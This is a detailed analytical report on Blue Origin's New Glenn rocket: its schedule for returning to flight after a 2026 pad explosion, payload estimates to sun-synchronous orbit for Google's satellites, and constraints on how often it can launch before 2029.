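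The public schedule did not change until the autumn. In late October, SatNews gave a November target, which looks too early because Blue Origin's founder, Jeff Bezos, told Fox News that month that he expected a flight in December. Limp told employees in a memo on November 4 that the date had moved to January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *蓝色起源新格伦火箭复飞推迟至2027年1月* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a CNBC report. EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of the same date.

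Limp called the change small and blamed it on delays in rebuilding the pad, including some from bad summer weather. An unnamed source told CNBC that the new date was about ten days later than the old one. If so, the old target was in the last ten days of December, which left Blue Origin almost no margin before its own deadline, and the target as of early November was in the first ten days of January.

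That date appears to have slipped as well. Galluccio (2026), in *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027*, reported on November 29 that an air-traffic planning system called CADENA listed the return flight for January 22 at the earliest and the next mission for February 20. Such listings are provisional, but if this one and CNBC's source are both right, the launch moved back by roughly two or three weeks in less than a month. When a schedule slips that quickly, more delays usually follow.

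The repairs have been fast by industry standards, although Washenko (2026) called them slow in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*. A launch on January 22 would come less than eight months after the explosion. SpaceX took about 15 months to return a Florida pad to service after a Falcon 9 exploded there in September 2016, but it had other pads to fly from and less reason to hurry.

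A launch on January 22 would also leave more than 23 months before Google's quarter begins, so Google can easily tolerate a delay of a few weeks or even several months in the return flight. The cause of any delay matters more to Google than its length. Bad weather during construction will no longer matter once the pad is finished, but an engine problem could still affect New Glenn in 2029.

### Ground tests of the upper stage

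Blue Origin also has to prove on the return flight that the upper-stage repairs made after NG-3 work. The months without flights have at least given the company time to test the stage more thoroughly.

In July, NASA agreed to let Blue Origin fire upper stages on the B-2 test stand at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, according to *NASA to Support Blue Origin New Glenn Rocket Testing, Advance Artemis* (Low, 2026). Blue Origin carried out a hotfire there on December 4. Testing a whole stage shows whether its tanks, valves, hydraulics and engines work together. Blue Origin used its first firing of a complete upper stage, a 15-second test in 2024, to check how these systems interacted, including the helium that keeps the tanks at the right pressure.

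*1 004 secondes de feu* (Lausson, 2026) reports that Blue Origin has also run a single BE-3U, the upper-stage engine, for 1,004 seconds (almost 17 minutes) without stopping, a record for the engine. The upper stage's first burn on NG-3 lasted about nine minutes, so the engine can run for much longer than a typical burn requires.

Neither kind of test closely reproduces the conditions of the NG-3 failure. That engine had completed one burn and then coasted for most of an hour before it failed to reach full thrust. During a coast, cold can spread slowly from the propellant tanks and pipes into nearby parts, and a small leak has time to freeze a line. A short hotfire ends too soon for that. A long run on a test stand gives a leak more time, but the engine fires throughout, and a single engine on a stand may not have the stage's hydraulic line beside it. Blue Origin could get closer by chilling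 a complete stage for an hour and then restarting it, but the test would still lack weightlessness and vacuum.

### How to tell whether the repair has worked

The first check will be another hotfire, with all seven BE-4s running on the rebuilt pad. A clean test would show that the pad can fuel and hold the rocket, but it would be weak evidence about the valve, because the old valve passed the same test several times.

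A rough calculation shows how weak. If Blue Origin ran one hotfire before each of New Glenn's first three launches, the booster's engines had started 42 times on the pad before May 28. Seven more starts that day bring the total to 49, with one disastrous valve failure. Suppose the repair did nothing and each start still carried a risk of 1 in 49. The next rocket has to get through 14 starts, seven in the hotfire and seven at launch, and the chance that it does so is

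(48/49)¹⁴ ≈ 0.75

A repair that did nothing would still have about a 75% chance of appearing to work on the return flight. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 145 clean starts, or ten missions with a hotfire each. The estimated risk of 1 in 49 per start is based on a single failure and excludes Vulcan's engines and tests on stands, so the true risk could be well above or below it. If the true risk is lower, even more clean starts would be needed.

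An explanation from Blue Origin would therefore be stronger evidence that the repair works than one good launch. If the company explains exactly how the valve failed, reproduces the failure with an old valve and shows that the new valve survives the same conditions, a few dozen tests on a stand could be more convincing than years of flights. The company should also be able to say it has closed every branch of the fault tree.

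Recovered boosters can also provide evidence, because Blue Origin can open the valves after a landing and check for wear. It may not publish what it finds, but outsiders will be able to see whether it reuses the engines. It replaced all seven before reusing a booster on NG-3. If it starts flying the same engines again with only light work between missions, it is probably satisfied with their condition.

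The second launch will be a better test of the repaired pad than the first. The February 20 listing would put it 29 days after the return flight, whereas NG-2 and NG-3 were five months apart. A gap of a month or two would suggest that the table, tower and crane were still in good condition after the first launch. A gap of half a year would suggest damage or a procedure that takes much longer than Blue Origin expected, unless the company was waiting for a satellite.

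Another fire at the base of the booster would be the clearest sign that the repair had failed, but less obvious signs would probably come first. Blue Origin might change the valve design again, replace engines after a hotfire, or start to blame engines instead of construction for its delays. ULA might stop flying Vulcan because of a BE-4. Several aborted countdowns with the same valve reading would also be a warning, but a single one would mean much less, since computers shut engines down whenever a reading looks wrong. An earlier shutdown on May 28 might have saved the rocket.

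The valve may also matter less by 2029. On November 5 Blue Origin announced Northstar, a new booster engine with 715,000 pounds of thrust. If New Glenn switches to Northstar before Google's launch, a long run of successful BE-4 flights will be weak evidence that the engines launching Google's satellites are reliable.

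## Working out how much New Glenn can carry to sun-synchronous orbit

If the repairs hold, the 7x2 version of New Glenn could probably carry about 30 tonnes from Florida to the kind of orbit Google wants, or two-thirds of its advertised 45 tonnes. This is an estimate because Blue Origin has not published a figure for a sun-synchronous orbit, and it assumes that the rocket performs as advertised, which no flight has shown. If the rocket fell well short, it might carry less than 20 tonnes, still enough for several satellites of moderate mass.

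### What the 45 tonnes assume

Blue Origin's *New Glenn Payload User's Guide* (2018) defines the figure as the mass New Glenn should deliver to a circular orbit at least 200 km up, with an inclination of 51.6 degrees, the same as the International Space Station's. The guide is a handbook for customers designing satellites to fit the rocket. This orbit is mainly useful as a standard for comparison. Few customers want to stay at 200 km, because air drag would bring most satellites down within days or weeks.

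The 45 tonnes include the hardware that holds and releases the satellites. This hardware can weigh a tonne or more when there are many satellites. The figure also applies to a mature rocket. Blue Origin planned to hold back some performance on early flights, partly to be sure of recovering the booster, and to offer it to customers as flights confirmed what the rocket could do.

The company has kept the same figure despite changing the rocket a good deal. Blue Origin's *New Glenn Update* (2025) announced more powerful engines for both stages. The thrust figures below come from that update and the guide.

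| | Plan in 2018 | Before the upgrades | After the upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster thrust, pounds | 3.85 million | 3.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Upper-stage thrust, pounds | 240,000 | 320,000 | 400,000 |
| Advertised payload to LEO | 45 tonnes | 45 tonnes | 45 tonnes |

The 45-tonne figure also appears in NASA's *Launch Services Program Fact Sheet* (2023), which predates the upgrades, and in Wall's *Blue Origin announces 3rd stage for its powerful New Glenn rocket* (2026), which was published after them.

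More thrust should mean more payload, because part of a rocket's thrust during a steep climb only holds it up against gravity, and a rocket that climbs faster uses less propellant doing this. Blue Origin is also chilling the propellants further below their boiling points, which makes them denser, so the tanks hold more and the pumps can push more mass through the engines each second. If upper-stage thrust has risen by two-thirds since 2018 and the advertised payload has not changed, the most likely explanation is that 45 tonnes was always a target, which the rocket has not yet reached.

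Other, weaker evidence also suggests a shortfall. AmericaSpace's *Blue Origin Achieves Orbit With New Glenn* (2025) relayed a report by Eric Berger of Ars Technica that the rocket might be underperforming, but called the report unconfirmed. *Rockets of Today*, a hobbyist's web page, says Blue Origin has admitted that it does not expect the first version to reach 45 tonnes. Neither source is strong alone, but Blue Origin's own guide also led customers to expect a shortfall at first. The 7x2 as it has flown probably cannot lift 45 tonnes, and nobody outside the company and its customers knows how large the shortfall is.

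The upgrades may close the gap well before 2029, since adding thrust is a fairly predictable way to increase payload. Blue Origin began phasing them in with NG-3 and planned to raise the upper stage's thrust over several missions. A BE-3U has already produced more than 211,000 pounds of thrust on a test stand, and the upgraded stage needs 200,000 from each of its two engines.

New Glenn's payloads so far have been too light to test the capacity figure much. BlueBird 7, the heaviest with a confirmed mass, weighed about 14% of it. Rosenberg's *Blue Origin launches New Glenn rocket into orbit on first attempt* makes the claim that NG-1 carried 20 tonnes look even weaker, because it describes the only payload as a prototype ring for attaching secondary satellites.

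The best indication of what the current New Glenn can lift is the load of 48 Amazon satellites that was waiting to fly in May. The satellites weighed 27 tonnes, and the hardware to hold and release them would bring the load to roughly 30 tonnes. Amazon and Blue Origin must both have believed that the rocket could lift that much, so 30 tonnes is a reasonable low estimate. The rocket may be able to lift more, since Amazon may have stopped at 48 satellites because it ran out of room or wanted a margin.

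Blue Origin says the larger 9x4 should carry more than 70 tonnes to LEO. The company did not give an altitude or inclination for that figure, so the estimates below assume the same reference orbit as for the 7x2.

### Why the sun-synchronous figure has to be an estimate

Launch companies often publish tables or curves of payload against altitude for the most popular orbits. ULA's *Vulcan User Guide* (2023), for instance, has a section on sun-synchronous performance. Blue Origin's guide has figures for the yardstick orbit and for geostationary transfer orbits, and the company asks customers to contact it about any others. NASA's fact sheet covers the same two destinations.

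Even an official number would need to be read with some care. NASA warns users of its launch performance website that the figures in its contracts often differ from what companies advertise, because the agency uses its own terms and assumptions. Google has presumably received a figure for its mission, with margins specific to that mission, but neither Google nor Blue Origin has released it.

An outsider can still estimate New Glenn's payload to sun-synchronous orbit fairly closely. Reaching that orbit takes more speed than reaching the reference orbit, and the rocket equation shows how much the extra speed reduces the payload.

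### Deriving the penalty

Earth's rotation accounts for more than half of the difference. The ground at the equator moves east at about 465 m/s, and a rocket on the pad is already moving with it. How much of that speed is useful depends on the direction of flight. For an orbit with inclination i, the gain is approximately

gain = 465 m/s × cos i

A rocket flying due east from Cape Canaveral, at 28.5 degrees north, gains about 409 m/s from the Earth's rotation. For an orbit inclined at 51.6 degrees, the gain is only 289 m/s. At 98 degrees, the rocket flies slightly against the rotation and loses about 65 m/s. Going from the 51.6-degree yardstick orbit to Google's therefore reduces the rotational contribution by 289 + 65, or 354 m/s. An estimate that started from a due-east launch would put the loss at 474 m/s and understate New Glenn's payload by almost two tonnes.

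The rest of the difference comes from altitude, which we assume is 650 km, as in Google's design example. The climb from 200 km that uses the least propellant is to speed up by about 128 m/s, coast halfway around Earth to the new height, and speed up again by about 126 m/s to make the orbit circular. This adds about 253 m/s, bringing the total penalty to about 607 m/s.

The rocket equation gives the propellant needed for a change in speed:

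Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after the burn. The encyclopedia article *New Glenn* lists the upper stage's specific impulse, a measure of engine efficiency, as 445 seconds, which corresponds to an exhaust speed of 4,364 m/s. For a Δv of 607 m/s, m₁/m₀ is 0.870, so 13% of the total mass that would have reached the yardstick orbit has to be propellant instead.

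That 13% applies to the empty upper stage as well as the payload, since the engines have to push both. The stage can't get any lighter, so the payload bears the whole loss. If the stage has a mass of S tonnes when its engines stop, the payload in tonnes is

payload = 0.870 × (45 + S) − S

Blue Origin has not published the stage mass, S. A light stage of this size might weigh 15 tonnes, while McDowell gives 28 tonnes for the one that flew on NG-3. The formula gives a payload of 37.2 tonnes with the light stage and 35.5 tonnes with the heavy one. Nearly doubling the stage mass changes the payload by less than two tonnes, so not knowing S adds little uncertainty to the estimate.

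The same method can be checked against Blue Origin's published payload to geostationary transfer orbit, the long ellipse, reaching up to 35,786 km, where rockets usually release television satellites. Reaching this orbit takes about 2,330 m/s more than the yardstick orbit, after allowing for the better push from Earth's rotation at 27 degrees. The method predicts a payload of 20.2 tonnes with the light stage and 14.8 with the heavy one. Blue Origin's guide gives 13.6 tonnes, and NASA gives 13. The heavy stage is clearly the better match, so the figures from here on assume that stage, at 28 tonnes.

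The small remaining gap suggests that the method slightly overestimates the payload. One reason may be that it replaces lost payload with extra propellant, which wouldn't fit if the tanks are already full when the rocket carries a 45-tonne payload. The rocket would then fly with less payload and the same amount of propellant. The lower weight would help the booster, but the sun-synchronous figure would still fall by another one or two tonnes.

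The stage also needs propellant to come back down afterward. At 200 km, drag brings an empty stage down quickly, but at 650 km a 28-tonne stage could stay up for decades, passing through one of the most crowded parts of LEO. Lowering one side of its orbit into the atmosphere takes about 170 m/s, or 1.1 tonnes of propellant. Carrying that propellant to orbit reduces the payload to about 34 tonnes.

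This flight plan also requires more from the engines than they have delivered for New Glenn's customers so far. According to the guide, the upper stage typically starts three times to reach a circular orbit and may need a fourth start, the most it can do, for disposal. On NG-3, one engine failed to reach full thrust on the second start.

### The route from Florida

The rotation term depends only on the inclination of the orbit, not the latitude of the pad, so it is the same for every launch site. Vandenberg Space Force Base in California is farther north than Cape Canaveral, so the ground there moves more slowly, but a rocket heading almost due south gets hardly any use from the ground's eastward speed at either site. California's advantage is the open ocean to the south.

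The direct route from Cape Canaveral to a 98-degree orbit points about 10 degrees west of due south and runs down the length of the Florida peninsula. No regulator would allow a large rocket to fly over so many people so early in its climb. Since 2020, SpaceX has avoided this problem with Falcon 9 by using a dogleg, which is a turn during the climb. The rocket starts out over the Atlantic, turns onto the right heading once it is clear of southern Florida, and crosses Cuba when it is high and fast.

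The turn wastes speed because some of what the rocket has already gained points the wrong way. Suppose it is moving at speed v, at an angle θ to its final direction, and needs to end up at speed V. The speed still to be added is

√(V² + v² − 2·V·v·cos θ)

Without the turn, the upper stage would have to add only V − v. A reasonable guess is that New Glenn would be moving at about 2 km/s (v) when the booster separates, and it has to reach 7.8 km/s (V). If the upper stage did all the turning after separation, a 20-degree turn would add about 160 m/s to the speed change it must supply, and a 30-degree turn about 350 m/s. Turning earlier, at a lower speed, would add less.

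The table combines these losses for a 650 km sun-synchronous orbit. Each figure allows for bringing the upper stage down and includes the mass of the hardware that holds the satellites. The 9x4 column assumes a 40-tonne upper stage, a guess based on its four engines.

| Route | Extra speed needed | 7x2, if it lifts 45 tonnes to LEO | 7x2, if it lifts only 30 | 9x4, if it lifts 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
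| Direct, from California | 607 m/s | 34 tonnes | 21 tonnes | 54 tonnes |
| Florida, 20-degree turn | 767 m/s | 32 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 51 tonnes |
| Florida, 30-degree turn | 957 m/s | 30 tonnes | 17 tonnes | 47 tonnes |

Launching from Florida instead of California would reduce the 7x2's payload by roughly two to five tonnes, which is much less than the uncertainty over how well the rocket performs.

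The booster also needs somewhere to land. On NG-2, the landing ship was 375 miles (about 600 km) offshore, according to the *New Glenn* article. The same distance on a southward path would put the ship between the Bahamas and Cuba, probably in or close to Bahamian waters. SpaceX has landed boosters in the Bahamas with the government's agreement, but Blue Origin would need its own arrangement. Blue Origin could also give up the booster, which would free the propellant reserved for landing and raise the payload, but it would lose a booster designed for at least 25 flights.

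There is no public sign that New Glenn has permission to fly south from Florida. The FAA's *Blue Origin New Glenn*, a page about the rocket's license, describes launches from Cape Canaveral and landings on a platform in the Atlantic, but doesn't mention southward or polar flights. Blue Origin's guide covers accuracy in LEO only for inclinations between 28 and 51.6 degrees, and assigns high-inclination missions to a future pad at Vandenberg. But Blue Origin may well have changed its plans since then, because it wrote the guide two years before SpaceX began using the southern route.

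Falcon 9's permission to cross Cuba would not automatically apply to New Glenn, which is much bigger. The FAA has to judge the risk to people under the flight path, which depends partly on how likely the rocket is to fail. New Glenn's short flight record includes an upper-stage failure, so Blue Origin may find it harder to make the case for crossing Cuba. A run of successful flights in 2027 and 2028 would strengthen that case and Google's confidence in the rocket. New Glenn also has an automatic flight safety system that can end a flight without waiting for a command from the ground, which matters on a route with land so close on both sides.

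I think this permission is one of the more useful things to watch. Blue Origin has enough time to get it, and an application or environmental document describing southward flights would be good evidence that the company is preparing for missions like Google's.

### The planned pad in California

A pad at Vandenberg would remove most of these difficulties, but it almost certainly won't be ready in time. In April 2026 the US Space Force chose Blue Origin for final talks about developing Space Launch Complex 14 (SLC-14), at the southern end of the base. As of October the site was still undeveloped and needed a full environmental review before major work could begin, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads* (2026).

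Blue Origin has been planning to launch from Vandenberg since at least 2018, when its guide mentioned a pad there. In 2023, the company and the Space Force had SLC-9 in mind rather than SLC-14. Blue Origin's record in Florida isn't encouraging either, since it leased Launch Complex 36 in 2015 and didn't launch from it until January 2025, though much of that time went into developing the rocket. To launch for Google in early 2029, the company would have to complete the review and turn SLC-14 from bare ground into a working pad in a little over two years.

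So New Glenn will almost certainly launch from Florida, either as the 7x2 from pad 36A or as the 9x4 from pad 36B, which is still under construction.

### How heavy the satellites might be

The mass of Google's satellites can be estimated from their specific power, the electrical power a satellite supplies per kilogram of its total mass. A satellite that supplies 100 kilowatts at 25 watts per kilogram has a mass of four tonnes.

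Specific power varies widely between satellites. A large six-tonne television satellite might supply 20 kW, or about 3 watts per kilogram. SpaceX's flat Starlink internet satellites probably supply several tens of watts per kilogram. Google's satellites should have a higher specific power than the television satellite, because nearly everything on board is there to collect power, use it or get rid of the heat.

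Adding up the main parts gives a rough idea for a 100 kW satellite, near the upper end for a rack:

- **Solar panels:** about 290 square meters, if each square meter supplies 350 watts. At 1.5 to 3 kg per square meter, that is 0.4 to 0.9 tonnes.
- **Radiators:** about 90 square meters, if they run at around 60 °C and emit heat from both faces. At 5 to 8 kg per square meter, that is 0.5 to 0.7 tonnes.
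- **Computers and shielding:** perhaps 0.5 to 1 tonne, assuming that Google leaves out the heavy steel cabinet.
- **Everything else:** structure, wiring, pumps, thrusters and laser links might add half as much again.

The satellite's total mass is between two and four tonnes, which works out to 25 to 50 watts per kilogram. A first attempt is more likely to be near the heavy end, because engineers add margin where they lack experience and satellites tend to gain mass during development. A rack that draws only 40 kW would need much smaller panels and radiators, so the satellite might weigh one or two tonnes.

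### How many would fit

The 30-degree turn from Florida is a suitably cautious case for estimating the number of satellites per flight. Subtracting two tonnes for the hardware that holds the satellites leaves 28 tonnes for satellites if the 7x2 meets its advertised figure, and 15 tonnes if it can lift only 30 tonnes to LEO.

| Mass of each satellite | Specific power at 40 kW | Specific power at 100 kW | Satellites in 28 tonnes | Satellites in 15 tonnes |
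|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 40 W/kg | 100 W/kg | 28 | 15 |
| 2 tonnes | 20 W/kg | 50 W/kg | 14 | 7 |
| 4 tonnes | 10 W/kg | 25 W/kg | 7 | 3 |
| 8 tonnes | 5 W/kg | 13 W/kg | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are only for mass, but the satellites also have to fit inside the fairing. Blue Origin advertises more than twice the usable volume of any other rocket, and its guide lists at least 450 cubic meters. For heavy loads, most of that is a cylinder about 6.2 meters wide and 11.4 meters tall, with a tapering space above it.

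The panels and radiators have to fold up for launch. Suppose Google builds a flat satellite measuring 4 by 4.5 meters, which just fits across the cylinder. Sixteen layers of solar panel, each 3 cm thick, would make a stack 48 cm high. Five layers of radiator at 5 cm each would add 25 cm, and the computers perhaps another 11 cm. Each folded satellite would be 84 cm thick, so 13 would fit one above another in the cylinder.

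Thirteen satellites fill the cylinder, and they total 28 tonnes if each has a mass of about 2.15 tonnes. Above that threshold, the rocket reaches its mass limit before it runs out of room. At four tonnes each, it can carry only seven satellites, which leaves nearly half the cylinder empty. At two tonnes each, the two limits almost coincide. If the rocket can carry only 15 tonnes, the threshold falls to about 1.15 tonnes per satellite.

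Amazon's load is some evidence that the packing is realistic. Its 27 tonnes of satellites in a 450-cubic-meter fairing come to 60 kg per cubic meter, almost the density that 28 tonnes of Google satellites would need. Google could pack more tightly with flexible solar panels that roll up, but large deployable structures are risky because a panel that jams after launch can cripple a satellite.

The payload adapter is unlikely to limit the load. The stronger of the two standard adapters in Blue Origin's guide holds 37.2 tonnes, which is too little for the full 45 tonnes but well above any of the 7x2's sun-synchronous figures.

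### Would Google fill the rocket?

Five satellites of two to four tonnes each would weigh 10 to 20 tonnes in total. An upgraded 7x2 could carry them with at least eight tonnes to spare. A rocket with the low-case capacity could still carry five two-tonne satellites, but only three four-tonne ones. Capacity would be a serious problem only if Google's satellites are heavy and Blue Origin's upgrades fall short.

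Google could also make up a small shortfall in several ways. Flying at 500 km instead of 650 km would let New Glenn carry a little over a tonne more. Blue Origin could release the satellites even lower and let them climb with their own thrusters, as many internet satellites do, although their big panels and radiators would create a lot of drag on the way up. Or Google could leave one satellite behind, which would hurt an experiment far less than a commercial service.

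The choice of such a large rocket may reflect Google's plans for the satellites. A Falcon 9 could probably carry about ten tonnes to a similar orbit, so Google would have little need for New Glenn's lifting power if it were launching only five two-tonne satellites. It may be planning heavier satellites or more of them, or it may want the wide fairing to use simpler folding panels. It may also just want another launch company besides SpaceX, which has its own plans for computing in orbit.

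The 9x4 could carry the load even more easily, with a capacity of around 47 tonnes from Florida and a fairing 8.7 meters across, but it is untried and Google probably doesn't need it for this flight. The third stage that Blue Origin announced in November would mostly add mass to a flight carrying a few satellites to LEO, since the company designed it for geostationary orbit, the Moon and deep space.

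## Judging how often New Glenn can fly by 2029

New Glenn will probably fly about ten times between its return to service and the end of 2028, far fewer than Blue Origin is planning. That would still give Google a useful number of flights to judge the rocket by. The estimate depends mostly on how much weight to give the company's plans relative to its record.

### The record and the forecasts

New Glenn launched three times in fifteen months, with 301 days between the first and second launches and 157 between the second and third. It has not flown since April 19, 2026. If it returns on January 22, 2027, the earliest date in the provisional listing, the gap before its fourth launch will be 278 days.

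Blue Origin has expected many more launches than this every year. In 2024, Limp expected two launches that year and a quick climb to 12 a year, according to the space news outlet Payload, but the rocket did not fly until January 2025. He then expected six to eight launches in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). For 2026, the company had planned as many as eight to 12 (Dinner, 2026, *Blue Origin adding second pad to Cape Canaveral launch complex*).

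| Year | Launches Blue Origin expected | Launches it made |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 2026 | 8 to 12 | 1 |

Over the three years, Blue Origin made between 14% and 19% of the launches it expected. The explosion explains much, but not all, of the shortfall in 2026. Before the explosion, the fourth launch could have come on June 4, 46 days after the third. If Blue Origin had then launched every 46 days, it would have made six launches that year.

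Still, that 46-day gap is the best sign that the company was speeding up, especially since it spent 33 of those days investigating a failure. It is weaker evidence than an actual launch, because launch dates often slip in the last week.

In October 2026 Blue Origin set a much higher target. Spaceflight Now reported that Ian Richardson, the company's senior vice president of operations, said new buildings and pads in Florida would support "multiple flights per week by the end of the decade." Two flights a week would be 104 a year. The quarter in which Google needs New Glenn comes before the end of the decade, so the rocket could meet this target and still be flying much less often in that quarter.

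The target also depends on money that Blue Origin may not have raised yet. Ars Technica's *Blue Origin may need external funding to hit ambitious launch targets* (2026) reports that Limp told employees the company would need outside investment to launch significantly more often, and that a single investor could not provide enough.

### Pads and the launch license

New Glenn has only the rebuilt pad 36A until Blue Origin finishes pad 36B for the larger 9x4. As of August, the company had given no date for finishing 36B or for the 9x4's first flight, according to Dinner. It also plans two more pads in Florida, according to Slashdot's *Blue Origin Announces $330M Upgrades to Rocket Facilities* (2026), but has not said exactly where. Those two pads are unlikely to add launches by early 2029. Pad 36B might, though its first few launches will be test flights of a new rocket and will probably be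 far apart.

The launch rate in 2027 therefore depends on how quickly crews can prepare pad 36A for the next launch. The provisional listing puts the second launch 29 days after the return flight, a pace of about 12 a year. SpaceX has launched twice in less than three days from its busiest Florida pad, but it attaches satellites to the rocket in a hangar, while Blue Origin will now attach them on the pad.

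New Glenn's current launch license sets a similar limit of 12 launches a year from Launch Complex 36, according to the FAA. Blue Origin has asked to raise the limit for 36A to 50, or about one a week. The FAA held a public hearing on October 22 and took comments until October 30, but it had not announced a decision by early December.

The FAA has to consider how more launches and landings would affect noise, wildlife, shipping and air traffic. In 2025, SpaceX's request to increase launches at a nearby pad from 50 a year to 120 took about six months to go from draft review to approval. At that speed, Blue Origin would have an answer in the spring of 2027. The government wants these reviews to move faster, and the FAA proposed easing them in July, according to Pawlyk (2026), in *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*.

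A refusal would do little harm in 2027, because New Glenn is unlikely to reach 12 launches that year. It would matter more in 2028, particularly if 9x4 launches from 36B counted toward the same limit.

### Boosters and landing ships

A reusable booster can fly again only after a ship has brought it back and crews have checked and repaired it. With N boosters that each need T days between launches, the highest possible rate is

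launches per year = 365 × N / T

In 2024 Blue Origin was aiming for a T of 30 days, according to Payload. The only booster to fly twice flew again after 157 days, with seven new engines. Blue Origin could also have been waiting for the satellite or the upper stage, so the booster may have been ready sooner, and 157 days is an upper limit on how long the work on it took.

Blue Origin has not said how many boosters it has. It has lost two and still has the one that flew NG-2 and NG-3. Payload reported in 2024 that the company was finishing a fourth, and Limp said in June 2026 that production of 7x2 stages was continuing. Blue Origin should therefore have at least two boosters by the return flight. Two boosters, each flying every 157 days, could make fewer than five launches a year. They could make 12 if each flew every 60 days, and 24 if each flew every 30 days.

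If nine landings in ten succeed, a program of 12 launches a year would lose a booster about every ten months. Blue Origin would have to build more than one a year to keep the fleet the same size.

Blue Origin is constructing a building near the pads where it plans to service returned boosters. The building should save time, but the hardest part of a fast turnaround is learning which components need attention after a flight. Blue Origin has only two landings to learn from, both by the same booster.

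The landing ship is less of a problem. If a round trip takes ten days, including waiting at sea and unloading the booster, one ship can support 36 launches a year. Spaceflight Now reports that Blue Origin will add two more. Three ships could support about 110 launches a year, slightly more than two a week, so the company seems to have sized its fleet for the October target. For now, a second ship would mainly serve as a backup, since damage to the only one could force Blue Origin to delay a launch or give up a booster.

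### Upper stages and engines

Over time, Blue Origin can't fly New Glenn more often than it builds upper stages. In November 2025, Limp said the company was building one a month and called upper stages the main limit on its pace, according to *After last week's stunning landing, here's what comes next for Blue Origin*. The company was trying to build enough hardware for well over a dozen flights in 2026, and 24 at most.

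Later events roughly support the figure of one a month. At that rate, Blue Origin should have finished six or seven stages between that interview and the explosion. It used one on NG-3, lost one in the explosion, and had three more in the hangar, which makes five. Others may have been at the factory.

The grounding has also given Blue Origin time to build up a stock of upper stages. In the company's collected updates, Limp said it would keep building 7x2 stages and store them. At one a month, the three surviving stages would have grown to about ten by late January 2027, allowing for about one used in testing. Another 12 built during the year would give Blue Origin enough for more than 20 flights in 2027, so a shortage of upper stages should not limit New Glenn's flights that year.

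Limp seemed to expect as much. In November 2025, he said Blue Origin wanted to be able to make 20 upper stages a year and added, "The question is, can we get to an operational cadence?" (*Blue Origin planning next New Glenn flight for early next year*).

For later years, the company is building a $330 million factory for the 9x4's upper stages. It expects to finish the factory by the summer of 2027 and could eventually make up to 150 stages a year there. Ars Technica's *Blue Origin certainly has ambitious launch targets for New Glenn* describes a job advertisement that listed production rates of 12 stages a year at the time, 60 a year by the third quarter of 2028 and 100 a year by 2029. A company official confirmed the numbers.

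Most of that production would be useless until 36B is ready. Building 60 of the four-engine 9x4 upper stages a year would also take 240 BE-3Us, ten times the 24 needed for twelve 7x2 stages.

The supply of BE-4 engines for the booster is harder to judge because Blue Origin does not publish how many it makes. In *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the company must also make enough for Vulcan, which uses up two per launch.

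How many times each engine can fly probably matters more than how many engines go to Vulcan. At 12 New Glenn launches a year, replacing every booster engine after each flight, as Blue Origin did before NG-3, would take 84 engines a year. Flying each engine five times would reduce that to about 17. Monthly Vulcan launches would take 24 a year. Vulcan needs fewer engines while ULA investigates its November failure, so Blue Origin may have some to spare.

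### Preparing the satellites

Before a launch, crews must test and fuel the satellites, attach them to the hardware that releases them and close the fairing around them. Blue Origin started building a new center for this work at Cape Canaveral in 2026. It will handle up to 16 missions a year, with four large processing bays and two for closing the fairing, according to WFTV's *Blue Origin breaks ground on new payload processing facility at Cape Canaveral* (2026).

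The US Space Force is helping pay for it and will use it for its satellites. Trade and Industry Development's *Blue Origin to Construct Rocket Refurbishment Facility Near New Glenn Launch Pad* reports that Blue Origin won a $78.25 million contract to start processing national security spacecraft by 2028.

Sixteen missions a year is far below two flights a week. Amazon prepares its internet satellites in its own building nearby, so the center does not have to handle every New Glenn payload. But Google's satellites would probably need a bay there or in an older building, and several large spacecraft with folded panels and radiators could occupy that bay for weeks. If a military satellite needed the same bay, Google could miss its launch date even if a rocket were ready.

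### How the limits combine

All of these things have to be available for every launch, so the one with the lowest capacity sets the highest possible rate:

launch rate ≤ the smallest of (pads, license, boosters, upper stages, engines, ships, payload processing)

Improving the others makes no difference until the lowest one improves. The "today" figures below assume a 29-day gap between launches at 36A, two boosters and a ten-day trip for the ship.

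| | Launches a year it could support today | What Blue Origin plans |
|---|---|---|
| Pads | About 12 | 36B and two more in Florida |
| License | 12 | 50 from 36A |
| Boosters | 5 at 157 days each, 12 at 60 days | 30-day turnaround |
| Upper stages | 12, plus about ten in storage | Up to 150 a year |
| BE-4 engines | Unknown | Unknown |
| Landing ships | 36 | Three ships, about 110 launches |
| Payload processing | Unknown | 16 more |

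Of the known limits, booster availability allows the fewest flights. Once crews can prepare a booster in about 60 days, New Glenn could fly about once a month, but the pad, the license and eventually the supply of upper stages would then limit it to roughly that rate. To fly much more than 12 times a year, Blue Origin has to improve all four. A delay to any one would cancel most of the benefit of improving the others, so forecasts that go quickly from a few launches a year to dozens deserve skepticism.

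Even 12 is an upper limit rather than a prediction, because everything a launch needs has to be ready at the same time. Suppose a launch needs the rocket, the pad, the satellites, the ship and good weather, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready on the planned day. The chance that all five are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A late satellite can also hold up the pad for the next customer.

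### Three cases through early 2029

The slow, middle and fast cases differ in when New Glenn returns to flight, how long Blue Origin takes between launches and how much time it loses to failures. In each case, the time between launches in the first quarter of 2029 is the same as in 2028.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight | March 31, 2027 | January 22, 2027 | January 22, 2027 |
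| Gap between launches in 2027 | 100 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Gap between launches in 2028 | 60 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Time lost to failures in 2028 | Six months | Two months | None |
| **Launches in 2027** | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **Launches in 2028** | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total before 2029** | 6 | 16 | 42 |
| **Launches in the first quarter of 2029** | 1 or 2 | 3 | 7 |

For example, in the middle case New Glenn flies on January 22, 2027, and every 60 days after that. The sixth launch falls on November 18 and the seventh in January 2028. A two-month grounding in 2028 leaves 305 days, enough for ten launches 30 days apart.

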